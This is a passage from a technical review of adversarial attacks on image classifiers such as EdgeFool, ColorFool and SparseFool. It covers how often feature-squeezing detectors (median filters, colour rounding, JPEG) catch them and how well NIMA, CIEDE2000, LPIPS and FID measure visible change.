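The EdgeFool paper tested seven attacks against ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, altering 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three for each label, and 3,000 pictures from Private-Places365, a collection of scenes from 60 privacy-sensitive categories. Each of the paper's six detectors used a single filter, either a median filter (2×2 or 3×3) or rounding to 16, 32, 64 or 128 levels per colour channel. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that four of these detectors flagged when the target was ResNet-50. N-FGSM and P-FGSM are versions of the Fast Gradient Sign Method, and both cap the L-infinity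 norm.

| Attack | Median 2×2 | Median 3×3 | 16 colour levels | 128 colour levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99 | 92 | 99 | 88 |
| P-FGSM | 95 | 98 | 45 | 1 |
| DeepFool | 62 | 55 | 48 | 11 |
| SparseFool | 42 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| N-FGSM | 40 | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| EdgeFool | 32 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| SemanticAdv | 14 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Each detector flags 5% of unaltered photographs, so that is the baseline for these detection rates. A detector that flags only 9% of adversarial images is therefore close to useless.

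How the attacks rank by detectability depends on the filter. With the 2×2 window, SemanticAdv is the hardest to detect, and SparseFool is easier to detect than EdgeFool. With the 3×3 window, SparseFool is harder to detect than EdgeFool and ties with SemanticAdv. With 16 colour levels, EdgeFool is harder to detect than SemanticAdv.

The rates also vary with the classifier and the kind of picture:

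| Attack | AlexNet, ImageNet, 2×2 | AlexNet, ImageNet, 3×3 | ResNet-50, scenes, 2×2 | ResNet-50, scenes, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 85 | 51 | 48 | 33 |
| P-FGSM | 93 | 93 | 86 | 96 |
| DeepFool | 48 | 24 | 49 | 35 |
| SparseFool | 24 | 11 | 35 | 17 |
| N-FGSM | 29 | 17 | 39 | 39 |
| EdgeFool | 21 | 12 | 28 | 19 |
| SemanticAdv | 7 | 5 | 14 | 12 |

In the ColorFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that fooling a more accurate classifier takes larger changes, which make the images easier to detect. That fits the lower rates for AlexNet. Filtering an ordinary photograph may also shift a weak classifier's probabilities more, which would raise the detection threshold. This could also explain the results on scenes, where ResNet-50 was right only 55% of the time, compared with 73% on ImageNet. Neither explanation accounts for why detection of Carlini and Wagner's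 attack fell by half on scenes while detection of P-FGSM hardly changed.

### Why the larger window caught less of SparseFool

The detection rate for SparseFool drops from 42% with a 2×2 median filter to 9% with a 3×3 one, which is odd because the larger window should remove isolated pixels at least as well. This may be because the larger window also alters clean images more. The defender would then have to raise the detection threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, and would miss images that the smaller window catches.

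Thang and Matsui (2020), in *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters*, give a small example of filters disturbing the classification of unaltered images. Inception-v3 was 89% confident that an unaltered photograph showed a keyboard, 76% after a 3×3 median filter and 40% after a 5×5 one. Both filters made the network more confident about their other two photographs, of a vending machine and a computer mouse. But a few pictures like the keyboard are enough to raise the threshold, because it depends on the 5% of unaltered images that change most.

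Xu and colleagues published their thresholds, so their results allow a better test. The table shows how the threshold and the detection rates for two sparse-pixel attacks changed when the researchers enlarged the window from 2×2 to 3×3. Detection rates are percentages, and a range covers two choices of target label.

| Images | Threshold | Carlini and Wagner, L0 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.003 → 0.039 | 82–94 → 89–100 | 94–100 → 97–100 |
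| ImageNet | 1.15 → 1.66 | 98–100 → 91–100 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.13 → 1.94 | 98–100 → 75–93 | 84–88 → 4–8 |

On MNIST, where the threshold stayed very low, the larger window detected slightly more of the sparse changes, as expected. On CIFAR-10, the threshold rose almost to its maximum of 2, and detection of JSMA fell sharply. The explanation fits these results well, but it doesn't account for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is just as sparse but remained easy to detect.

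The likely reason is how confident the classifier was in the wrong label. If g and h are the lists of probabilities before and after filtering, the distance between them is

$$\|g-h\|_1 = 2\Big(1-\sum_i \min(g_i,h_i)\Big).$$

Suppose the classifier gave the right label a probability r before filtering, and filtering raises it. The sum is then at least r, so the distance can't exceed 2(1 − r), even if the filter undoes the attack completely. For example, an attacked image of a dog that is just past the decision boundary might get 0.48 for "wolf" and 0.46 for "dog". If filtering restores "dog" with full certainty, the distance is 2 × 0.54 = 1.08, which is below both ImageNet thresholds. With r = 0.30 the limit is 1.40, so only the 2×2 detector could flag the image.

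At a threshold of 1.94, the detector can flag a restored image only if the classifier gave the right label a probability below 0.03 before filtering. Xu and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner's L0 images on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of about 98% in the wrong label, which leaves about 2% for all the other labels combined. For JSMA the average was only 40% to 43%, so the right label probably still had a substantial share.

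The attacks were tuned to produce confident errors where possible, on the grounds that a system could easily reject uncertain ones. This made the adversarial images easier to detect with feature squeezing, so the high detection rates may not carry over to attacks that stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary.

SparseFool is such an attack because it stops once the label changes. In the later FilterFool experiments, a 3×3 median filter undid the attack on about 77% of SparseFool's images, but the EdgeFool detector with the same window flagged only 9%. The two figures come from separate runs on the same classifier and image collection. The filter removed most of the specks' effect, so SparseFool seems to have escaped detection because the threshold test failed. The EdgeFool paper gives neither its thresholds nor the classifier's confidence, so this remains an inference.

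A higher threshold cannot explain why the 3×3 detector caught more P-FGSM images than the 2×2 detector (98% compared with 95% on ImageNet, and 96% compared with 86% on scenes). The larger window probably removes more of this attack's noise, which covers the whole picture. If the classifier was also very confident in the wrong label, the distance could approach 2 and exceed even a high threshold.

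### Rounding the colours

Rounding to 16 levels detected 4% of EdgeFool's images and 11% of SemanticAdv's. Across both collections and all three classifiers, the rounding detectors flagged 0% to 6% of EdgeFool's images, and the rate exceeded 5% in only one of 24 tests. By this measure, EdgeFool's images were more stable than ordinary photographs.

The stopping rules of the two attacks may explain the difference. SemanticAdv stops at the first trial that changes the label, however narrowly, so a little rounding can shift the probabilities a good deal. EdgeFool continues until its smoothing error is also small enough, and in the meantime the training can keep lowering the adversarial loss, which widens the wrong label's lead. An image well past the decision boundary is stable under small changes of any kind, like an ordinary photograph classified with high confidence.

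Xu and colleagues' measurements of the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) on ImageNet support this account. Rounding to 32 levels flagged 2% of BIM's images, compared with 69% to 96% for Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack. The classifier's average confidence in the wrong label was 99.7% for BIM and 81% to 90% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. BIM's largest change to any pixel averaged about one level out of 255, while Carlini and Wagner's averaged between 1.5 and 2.5. The detection rates therefore fit the difference in confidence better than they fit Xu and colleagues' suspicion that BIM was hard to detect because its changes were larger.

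Shamsabadi and colleagues compared FilterFool with FilterFool-c, a version without the loss that lowers the scores of a whole group of related labels. The full version was more robust to rounding, median filtering and JPEG compression, which they attribute to the grouped loss.

Carlini and Wagner's attack is at the other extreme. Rounding to 128 levels changes a pixel value by at most about 1, yet it detected 88% of the attack's images on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The detection threshold for such light rounding is presumably very low, because it has little effect on unaltered photographs.

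### Why a recolouring survives a median filter

Shamsabadi and colleagues say SemanticAdv was the least detectable attack under median filtering because it shifts the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amount. The underlying reason is a property of the median. In a 3×3 window, the filter sorts nine values and returns the fifth. If an attack applies an increasing curve f to a colour channel, the values change but their order does not, so the fifth value is still the fifth:

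$$\mathrm{median}\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_9)\big)=f\big(\mathrm{median}(x_1,\dots,x_9)\big).$$

The median commutes with f, meaning that the two operations give the same result in either order. Adding 40 to every value therefore raises the median by 40. Squaring the values on a scale from 0 to 1, which darkens the channel, turns a median of 100 into 39. The property still holds with clipping at 255, because clipping may create ties but never reverses the order of the values.

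The rule also holds for Xu and colleagues' 2×2 window, because their software always returns the third-smallest of the four values. It would fail for software that averages the middle two. For example, if those are 100 and 200, and the colour change squares each value and divides by 255, averaging before the change gives 88 and averaging after it gives 98.

Filtering a recoloured photograph gives the same picture as recolouring the filtered original, so the two images the detector compares have the same tint and differ only by ordinary smoothing. A recoloured photograph should therefore set off the detector about as often as an unaltered one, which does so 5% of the time. SemanticAdv's detection rates on ImageNet were fairly close to that. With the 3×3 window they were 9% for ResNet-50, 7% for ResNet-18 and 5% for AlexNet, and with the 2×2 window they were 14%, 9% and 7%.

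Part of the excess over 5% probably comes from images near the boundary between two labels, where ordinary smoothing alone can change the result. Another part may come from the rule, which is exact only when the attack handles each channel separately. The colour curves of Zhao and colleagues meet that condition, but a change of hue does not, because a pixel's new red value also depends on its old green and blue values.

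A half turn of the hue wheel, for example, replaces each channel value c with M + m − c, where M and m are the pixel's largest and smallest values. To keep the arithmetic short, take a window of three pixels:

| | Original | After the hue shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | (200, 100, 50) | (50, 150, 200) |
| Pixel 2 | (180, 160, 20) | (20, 40, 180) |
| Pixel 3 | (120, 60, 110) | (60, 120, 70) |
| Median of each channel | (180, 100, 50) | (50, 120, 180) |

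Filtering first gives (180, 100, 50), and then shifting the hue gives (50, 130, 180). Shifting the hue first and then filtering gives (50, 120, 180), which differs by 10 in the green channel. These three pixels have very different colours. Neighbouring pixels on a wall or a car door are usually much more alike, so the difference is small.

ColorFool has the same problem, since it changes the a and b channels of Lab while the filter normally works on red, green and blue. It also shifts the colours of different regions by different amounts, so the rule can fail where a window straddles a border, but this affects few pixels. A straight vertical border down a 224 by 224 image crosses only the 3×3 windows centred on two columns of pixels, less than 1% of the picture.

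### Why filters remove some amplified detail

EdgeFool's images were easier to detect than SemanticAdv's because, according to Shamsabadi and colleagues, the median filter smooths out some of the detail that EdgeFool enhances. For example, suppose a lawn has a lightness of 60 and a one-pixel-wide blade of grass has a lightness of 62, which EdgeFool raises to about 67. A 3×3 median filter erases lines that thin, so the blade's lightness becomes 60 with or without the attack.

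A tuft five pixels wide mostly survives a median filter. A window in the middle of the tuft contains only tuft pixels, so the median there is 62 in the original image and 67 in the altered one. The filter therefore undoes the attack only where the detail is narrower than about half the window.

Within a small area, EdgeFool also applies something close to an increasing curve, so filtering the altered image gives roughly the same picture as filtering the original and then sharpening it. Filtering still weakens EdgeFool's changes more than it weakens a recolouring, because EdgeFool exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels and smoothing leaves fewer of them to exaggerate. A tint shifts every pixel regardless of its neighbours, so it has just as much effect on a smoothed image.

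The 3×3 window detected 13% of EdgeFool's images and the 2×2 window 32%, although by this reasoning the larger window should detect more. Its higher threshold may again be the reason.

### ColorFool's combined test

In the ColorFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues used more filters and combined them. They rounded colours to between 1 and 7 bits per channel (2 to 128 levels), applied median filters of 2×2, 3×3 and 5×5 pixels, and compressed images as JPEGs at quality settings of 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each of these 14 detectors had its own threshold for 5% false alarms. The test covered the three classifiers and two collections of large photographs from the EdgeFool study, plus all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

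The table gives the percentage of images that the whole set of filters failed to detect, for ResNet-50 and the private scenes. TI-BIM is a version of BIM designed to transfer better between classifiers.

| Attack | Undetected |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1 |
| BIM | 5 |
| SparseFool | 11 |
| TI-BIM | 19 |
| ColorFool-r | 72 |
| SemanticAdv | 73 |
| ColorFool | 75 |

The gap between restricted and unrestricted attacks is large, and the paper reports the same pattern for all classifiers and collections. The differences among the last three attacks are too small to rank them, so ColorFool's rules for skin, sky, water and plants made almost no difference to detection.

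Combining the filters greatly increased detection of SparseFool images. The ColorFool test, which combined them, flagged 89%. In the EdgeFool study, which used the same classifier and scenes, no single filter flagged more than 35%, and all six together could have flagged at most 80%, even if no two had flagged the same image.

Combining the detectors also raises the number of false alarms, and the paper gives no joint rate for them. An image apparently counts as detected if any of the 14 detectors flags it. If their false alarms were independent, at 5% each, the combined rate on unaltered images would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The false alarms surely overlap, because a photograph wrongly flagged with one median filter will tend to be flagged with another, so the true rate is probably well below 51% but above 5%. The filters flagged 25% of ColorFool's images and might have flagged about the same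 share of unaltered ones. The 99% detection rate for DeepFool is also less impressive than it would be at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### JPEG compression as a detector

JPEG compression was generally the most effective detector in this test. Xu and colleagues had considered it as another way to simplify images, but cited discouraging evidence from Kurakin and co-workers. In that earlier work, even compression at a quality setting of 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of the successful images from the Fast Gradient Sign Method with changes of up to 16 levels. The two results are compatible because those changes were large and undoing an attack is a stricter test than shifting the classifier's probabilities.

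JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for fine patterns. At quality 50, the usual table for brightness rounds the flat tone in steps of 16 and the finest pattern in steps of 99. If an attack brightens all 64 pixels by 4, the flat tone's strength rises by 32, or two steps, and the change survives. If it instead raises and lowers pixels by 4 in a fine checkerboard, the finest pattern's strength changes by at most 32. That is less than half a step, so JPEG rounds it to zero in a block with no such detail of its own.

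Both changes have the same L2 size and differ only in spatial frequency. This agrees with Shamsabadi and colleagues' view that restricted attacks are easier to detect because their changes have high frequencies. TI-BIM offers some further support. Unlike ordinary BIM, it blurs the gradient before each step, so neighbouring pixels change in similar ways. 19% of its images escaped detection, compared with 5% of BIM's.

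### Detecting an attack and restoring the label

Shamsabadi and colleagues also measured how often the altered images still fooled the classifier after applying the filter that worked best against each attack. Filtering restored the right label for about 70% of the images from DeepFool and SparseFool. More than 60% of the images from SemanticAdv, ColorFool-r and ColorFool still fooled the classifier, on every collection and with every network. In the later FilterFool experiments, fewer than 60% of the ColorFool images still fooled the classifier after a 2×2 median filter.

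On the private scenes, the combined detectors flagged 99% of DeepFool's images, so they must have caught many that no single filter could reliably repair. A photograph of a vending machine used by Thang and Matsui shows how this can happen. They altered it, with a cap on the L-infinity norm, until Inception-v3 was virtually certain that it showed a street sign. A 3×3 median filter reduced the probability of "street sign" to 0.5% but raised that of "vending machine" to only 5%. Nearly all the probability had moved, so the distance between the two predictions was close to 2. A detector would easily have flagged the image, but a system that classified the filtered copy would still have been wrong.

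With the 3×3 window, the filter usually restores the label of a SparseFool image, but the detector usually doesn't flag the image. A defender who only wants correct labels could classify filtered copies and would do fairly well against SparseFool, though with some loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. That would not help much against recolourings, for which both detection and restoration mostly fail.

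### Photo filters chosen to avoid detection

*Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021) describes an attack that takes the detector into account, unlike those in the EdgeFool and ColorFool studies. It combines imitations of popular Instagram filters, which change brightness, contrast and saturation, and applies the same combination to every picture. An evolutionary search favours combinations that often fool the classifier and that feature squeezing seldom flags.

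On 9,800 CIFAR-10 images that the search had not used, the filter combinations fooled the classifier 56% to 64% of the time, depending on the version of the search. Feature squeezing flagged 3.4% to 4.5% of the successful images. The median argument predicts these low detection rates, because much of the filters' effect is a smooth change in brightness and colour across the whole picture.

These rates are not comparable with those for EdgeFool or ColorFool, because only Baia and colleagues selected for low detection. They also tested one small network on very small images. They took their threshold from Xu and colleagues, so the false-alarm rate on their own network is unknown. A threshold that is too high for a network would make any attack look undetectable. In 2017, He and colleagues had taken the detection rate into account with an L2 attack that penalised the distance that feature squeezing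 measures, although Baia and colleagues believed that no earlier attack had done so.

### Older classifiers and defences made for small changes

AlexNet dates from 2012 and the ResNets from 2015. FilterFool's tests used the same three networks, so they don't show whether the results hold for newer designs. A median filter changes the pixels in the same way whatever the classifier, but the threshold depends on how smoothing a photograph affects the classifier's output. A network less affected by smoothing would allow a lower threshold, which might detect more of SparseFool's and EdgeFool's images. It would help less against recolouring, because the detector can't distinguish a recoloured image from an ordinary photograph with unusual colours.

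The detectors were also poorly suited to colour attacks, because median filtering, rounding and JPEG compression remove small or fine changes and do not test whether the classifier's answer depends on colour. The feature-squeezing procedure would also work with other simplifications, such as removing part of the colour from a picture, but neither the EdgeFool nor the ColorFool study tried one. Such a detector would need a higher threshold to avoid flagging unaltered pictures whose labels do depend on colour, such as those of lemons and limes.

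Retraining the classifier also failed to stop recolouring attacks. In the ColorFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 before and after a defence that combined a special training loss with adversarial training on BIM images. The defence cut BIM's success rate from 97% to 50% and SparseFool's from 99% to 69%, but ColorFool's stayed above 99% and SemanticAdv's rose from 87% to 97%. Shamsabadi and colleagues called for new defences against recolouring. Their tests predate diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean an image before classification.

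## What automated quality scores reported, 2018–2025

Tests with human viewers take time and money, so many papers on unrestricted attacks support their claims about appearance with automated scores. NIMA rates a picture without comparing it to another. CIEDE2000 and LPIPS measure how much an altered picture differs from its original, and the Fréchet distance compares a set of altered pictures with a set of ordinary ones.

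### NIMA and photo-contest ratings

In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained image classifiers to predict how people would rate a photograph. They replaced the last layer of each network with ten outputs, one for each possible rating, which predict the share of raters who would give that rating. The NIMA score is the mean of this distribution. If the network predicts that 30% of raters would give a 4, 40% a 5 and 30% a 6, the score is 5.

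NIMA's main training set was AVA, which contains about 255,000 photographs from online contests. Each photograph had about 200 ratings from amateur photographers, who scored its aesthetic quality from 1 to 10. Most average ratings are close to 5.5, and a network trained on them rarely predicts a score far from that, so differences between NIMA scores tend to be small.

Talebi and Milanfar trained a second model on TID2013, which contains 3,000 distorted versions of 25 photographs. People judged these by picking the better of two versions, and could look at the original while choosing. For one photograph, the versions with stretched contrast scored 6.80 and 6.69, while those with reduced contrast scored between 3.88 and 5.67, so people can evidently like a picture they know has changed.

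NIMA scores an image without comparing it to the original, so recolouring doesn't lower the score if the new colours are as attractive as the old ones. Strengthening detail could raise the score, as stretching contrast did with human raters, at least until the image looks harsh. Specks should lower the score, but NIMA was trained on pictures shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and if the user shrinks images the same way, a one-pixel speck in a large photograph partly blends into the surrounding pixels.

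### ColorFool's results

In the ColorFool paper, Shamsabadi and colleagues used the AVA version of NIMA. The table gives the mean scores of images made to fool ResNet-50.

| Images | Private scenes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.02 | 4.91 | 5.23 |
| BIM | 4.88 | 4.90 | 4.88 |
| TI-BIM | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.83 |
| DeepFool | 4.95 | 4.88 | 4.93 |
| SparseFool | 4.99 | 4.86 | 4.97 |
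| SemanticAdv | 5.05 | 5.01 | 4.80 |
| ColorFool-r | 5.24 | 5.05 | 5.24 |
| ColorFool | 5.22 | 5.04 | 5.24 |

The paper reports only means, but gives 4.4 as a typical standard deviation, similar for all attacks. That figure is almost certainly wrong. On a scale from 1 to 10 with a mean of 5.2, the largest possible standard deviation is √((5.2 − 1)(10 − 5.2)), or about 4.5, which would require every rating to be a 1 or a 10. The ratings of a single AVA photograph have an average standard deviation of 1.43, and predicted means for different photographs should vary less than that. The decimal point may be misplaced, since 0.44 would be a believable spread between photographs.

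Which figure is correct matters for the smaller differences. With 3,000 ImageNet pictures, a standard deviation of 4.4 gives each mean a standard error of 0.08, while 0.44 gives 0.008. ColorFool's lead of 0.01 over unaltered ImageNet pictures is negligible either way. SemanticAdv's lead of 0.03 on the scenes could easily be chance if the standard deviation is 4.4, but probably not if it is 0.44. A better test would subtract each photograph's score from its altered version's score and report the spread of those differences, which the paper does not do.

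Shamsabadi and colleagues concluded that ColorFool does not reduce perceived image quality, and the table supports that. But people may still notice the changes. SemanticAdv scored higher than unaltered pictures on two of the three collections, although the researchers call its colours unrealistic. ColorFool-r, whose colours they also call unrealistic, scored about the same as ColorFool, so ColorFool's colour rules made little difference to the NIMA score.

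A low NIMA score is also an unreliable sign of visible change. The paper describes DeepFool's alterations as unnoticeable and SparseFool's as noticeable, yet DeepFool scored lower than SparseFool on both collections of large photographs. These descriptions are the researchers' impressions, but if they are roughly right, NIMA measures appeal and is a poor guide to whether a picture looks altered.

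Image size may also have affected the comparison. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that ColorFool and ColorFool-r keep a photograph's original dimensions, which implies that the other attacks' outputs were resized or cropped. Cropping changes a photograph's composition, and Talebi and Milanfar blamed such changes for poor results when they trained NIMA on crops. All four restricted attacks scored within 0.05 of the unaltered pictures on CIFAR-10, where every picture is 32 by 32 pixels, but 0.26 to 0.40 below them on ImageNet. Some of the ImageNet loss may be due to resizing or cropping rather than to the attacks.

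### The case for NIMA

NIMA scores an image without comparing it to the original, which people who come across an adversarial image usually don't have either. It also takes little compute, since it needs only one pass through a network.

There is also evidence that it predicts ratings. According to *Learned Perceptual Image Enhancement* (2017), the predictions of a version built on the network Inception-v2 had a correlation of 0.660 with people's average ratings of AVA test photographs, and a rank correlation of 0.636. The correlation of 0.660 accounts for about 44% of the variation in those ratings. But the photographs differ in subject, lighting and composition, and a score that predicts ratings across such different photographs may not be sensitive enough to compare two versions of the same one.

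Shamsabadi and colleagues justified their choice by saying that NIMA "was shown to predict human preferences". The work they cite describes a challenge in which participants tried to make photographs more appealing while preventing software from recognising the scene. NIMA was built to predict which pictures people prefer, so the score is a reasonable check that an attack has not spoiled its pictures.

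### Natural Color Fool's comparison

*Natural Color Fool* reports two NIMA scores for six colour-change attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Images | "Technical" | "Aesthetics" |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.033 | 4.457 |
| ColorFool | 4.918 | 4.439 |
| Natural Color Fool | 4.939 | 4.360 |
| ACE | 5.008 | 4.328 |
| SemanticAdv | 4.924 | 4.326 |
| cAdv | 4.718 | 4.220 |
| ReColorAdv | 4.886 | 4.117 |

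According to the paper, the technical score comes from a model trained on AVA and the aesthetic score from one trained on TID2013. Talebi and Milanfar instead used AVA for aesthetics and TID2013 for technical faults such as noise and blur. Either the column names or the description of the training data must be wrong, so it is unclear which column measures aesthetics.

All six attacks scored below the unaltered pictures in both columns. ColorFool and SemanticAdv had almost the same score in the first column and differed by 0.11 in the second. In ColorFool's own paper, however, it scored 0.44 higher than SemanticAdv on ImageNet. The two studies used different pictures and probably different versions of NIMA, and image size could explain part of the 0.44 gap.

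Natural Color Fool's NIMA score fell by only about 0.1 in each column despite its large colour changes. ReColorAdv scored lower in both columns, although the Natural Color Fool paper criticises it for making relatively small changes. NIMA is therefore a poor measure of how much an attack has changed a picture. The paper fairly concludes from the table that its attack does not destroy perceptual quality, but the NIMA scores cannot support its claim that the images are "human-imperceptible".

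### Colour difference

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours, which manufacturers use to check displays and printed materials. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, give a rule of thumb for its values:

| Difference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | People cannot see it |
| 1 to 2 | Visible on close inspection |
| 2 to 10 | Visible at a glance |
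| Above 10 | Different colours |

CIEDE2000 starts from the two colours' Lab values and corrects for the regions of Lab space where distance doesn't match the difference people see. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses plain Lab distance instead, because the corrections mean an attack needs a lot of computation to minimise CIEDE2000.

To score a whole image, researchers compute the difference at every pixel and combine the results, for example by taking the square root of the sum of squares. Recolourings score badly this way. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a mild tint that changes every pixel by 5 totals 224 × 5 = 1,120. Turning a hundred black pixels white changes each by 100 and totals √(100 × 100²) = 1,000. The white pixels get the better, lower score, although the tint could pass for evening light.

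Strengthened detail also scores badly. If an attack raises the lightness of a grey pixel from 62 to 67, the formula gives a difference of about 4, which counts as visible at a glance. The formula compares each pixel only with its own original, so it gives the same value on a bare wall as on a lawn, where the surrounding texture would help to hide the change.

CIEDE2000 is better suited to attacks that try to keep every colour close to the original. Akhtar and colleagues describe a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that minimises CIEDE2000 instead of the L2 norm. Its changes are larger by the usual norms but apparently no more visible. The images also transfer better to other models and produce more confident errors.

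*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compares three such attacks on ImageNet. PerC-AL was designed around colour difference, and SSAH, the paper's own attack, changes only high frequencies. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Low-frequency change | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.27 | 0.67 | 152.51 |
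| PerC-AL | 98.78 | 1.59 | 90.62 |
| SSAH | 98.01 | 0.06 | 124.32 |

PerC-AL has the smallest colour difference and SSAH has the smallest low-frequency change, so each does best on the measure it was built around. PerC-AL also has the largest low-frequency change. Viewers may not notice the colour differences. If the totals are square roots of sums of squares and the pictures measure 224 by 224 pixels, the typical colour differences per pixel are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, all below the limit of visibility.

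### LPIPS

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two pictures by the responses they produce inside a neural network. Despite its name it is a distance, so 0 means no difference. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, give the formula as

$$D(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\omega_l\odot(\hat\theta^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat\theta'^{\,l}_{hw})\big\|^2,$$

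and the computation has four steps:

1. Run both pictures through a trained image classifier and record the responses in several layers. Layer l has H × W positions, with a list of responses at each.
2. Scale every list to length 1, which gives θ̂ for the original and θ̂′ for the altered picture.
3. At each position, subtract one list from the other, multiply the entries by the weights ω, and add up the squares.
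4. Average the results over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

Step 2 should make LPIPS less sensitive to strengthened detail. Suppose two edge-detecting units respond to a patch of grass with values of 3 and 4. Scaled to length 1, this list of responses becomes (0.6, 0.8). If an attack triples the grass's contrast and the responses also triple, to 9 and 12, the scaled list is still (0.6, 0.8) and the distance at that point is zero. Real networks do not respond in exact proportion, so some distance will remain.

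The averaging in step 4 tends to give sparse changes lower LPIPS distances. In a layer with 224 by 224 positions where each unit covers 3 by 3 pixels, a hundred scattered specks affect at most 900 of the 50,176 positions, less than 2%. Units in deeper layers cover larger areas, so specks count for more there. A recolouring can change responses across the whole picture, and LPIPS counts those changes whether or not the new colours are plausible.

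Wang and colleagues' Demiguise attack minimises LPIPS together with a term that falls as the classifier gets closer to an error. They compared it with versions that minimised SSIM or the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure based on mean squared error. All three fooled the classifier every time. In the example pictures, the signal-to-noise version left obvious grain and the SSIM version left noise along the edges of the frame, while Demiguise's changes looked more like a shift in lighting or contrast, as we would expect from step 2. The researchers judged these visual differences themselves, from a few examples.

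The same paper calls ColorFool's colours "obvious and misleading", although ColorFool's images had scored as high on NIMA as unaltered ones. Both assessments can be right, because a vivid picture can be attractive and still obviously recoloured.

### Attacks that minimise any score

An attacker who minimises a distance has to decide how much weight to give it relative to fooling the classifier. The best weight can differ by orders of magnitude from one picture to the next, so older methods ran the whole search repeatedly with different weights. The attack by Rony and colleagues, called ALMA, adjusts the weight as it goes:

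1. Check whether the classifier still gives the right label, and by what margin.
2. Raise the weight on fooling the classifier if the label is still right, and lower it if the label is wrong. Average the new weight with earlier ones to avoid sudden jumps.
3. Change the picture slightly to reduce the distance plus the weighted margin.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, return the misclassified picture with the smallest distance.

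In one example with a handwritten digit, the averaging in step 2 reduced the L2 size of the final change from 2.13 to 1.71.

ALMA can minimise L1, L2, CIEDE2000, LPIPS or SSIM distance. A low distance is weak evidence that a change is invisible when the attack was minimising that same distance. The search may find changes that people notice but the score does not capture, such as the noise that the SSIM version of Wang and colleagues' attack left around the frame.

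### Fréchet distance between sets of images

The Fréchet inception distance, FID, compares two sets of pictures. It runs every picture through an Inception network, takes a list of features from each, and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features for each set:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose a feature that responds to fine texture has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If an attack strengthens the detail in every picture and raises the feature by 3, the distance is 3² = 9. If it raises the feature by 3 in half the pictures and lowers it by 3 in the rest, the mean stays at 10, the standard deviation rises to about 3.6, and the distance is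 only about 2.6.

FID is therefore most sensitive to faults that all the pictures share, such as specks, grain or heavy sharpening. Recolourings with believable colours that vary from picture to picture should score well, because the set as a whole still resembles ordinary photographs. A few absurd pictures in a thousand will hardly affect the score.

Xiang and colleagues converted FID to a percentage on which higher is better, 100 × √(1 − FID/200), with any FID above 200 counted as 200. On the network VGG19, their attack scored 99.65 and projected gradient descent, a close relative of BIM, scored 99.00. These scores correspond to FIDs of about 1.4 and 4.0, a nearly threefold difference that the percentages make look trivial. An FID of 50 would still score 87.

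### What authors report now

*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and measures visual quality with FID and LPIPS. The table shows its results for images made to fool ResNet-50. DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are restricted attacks that add noise, and DiffAttack is an earlier diffusion-based attack.

| Images | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
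| Unaltered | 57.8 | – |
| DI-FGSM | 85.3 | 0.143 |
| PI-FGSM | 97.9 | 0.136 |
| ReColorAdv | 63.4 | 0.154 |
| cAdv | 65.7 | 0.156 |
| DiffAttack | 62.6 | 0.137 |
| IDATA | 59.8 | 0.133 |

The unaltered pictures had an FID of 57.8. They would have scored 0 if compared with themselves, so Pan and colleagues must have used a different set of photographs as the reference. The informative figure is therefore the rise above 57.8, which is 2.0 for IDATA, 5.6 for ReColorAdv and 27.5 for DI-FGSM.

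The two recolouring attacks score much better than the two noise attacks on FID but worse on LPIPS. Recoloured photographs still resemble photographs in general, which is enough for a good FID, but each differs from its own original across the whole image, which raises LPIPS. Reporting only one of the two scores could therefore make either kind of attack look better, depending on the score.

Some of the LPIPS values also look unreliable. Pan and colleagues attacked four networks with PI-FGSM, and its LPIPS was between 0.136 and 0.147 on three of them but 0.358 on the fourth, while its FID stayed between 88 and 98. That run may have used different settings, or the 0.358 may be a mistake.

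IDATA's LPIPS is low partly because the attack minimises LPIPS in its training loss. The loss does not include FID, so IDATA's lead on FID is better evidence of image quality. Pan and colleagues describe DiffAttack's pictures as unnaturally sharp, a fault they say IDATA avoids, but the two attacks differ by only 0.004 in LPIPS. If the description is accurate, the difference in sharpness that the researchers could see barely affected LPIPS.

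## Diffusion-based attacks and newer defences, 2022–2026

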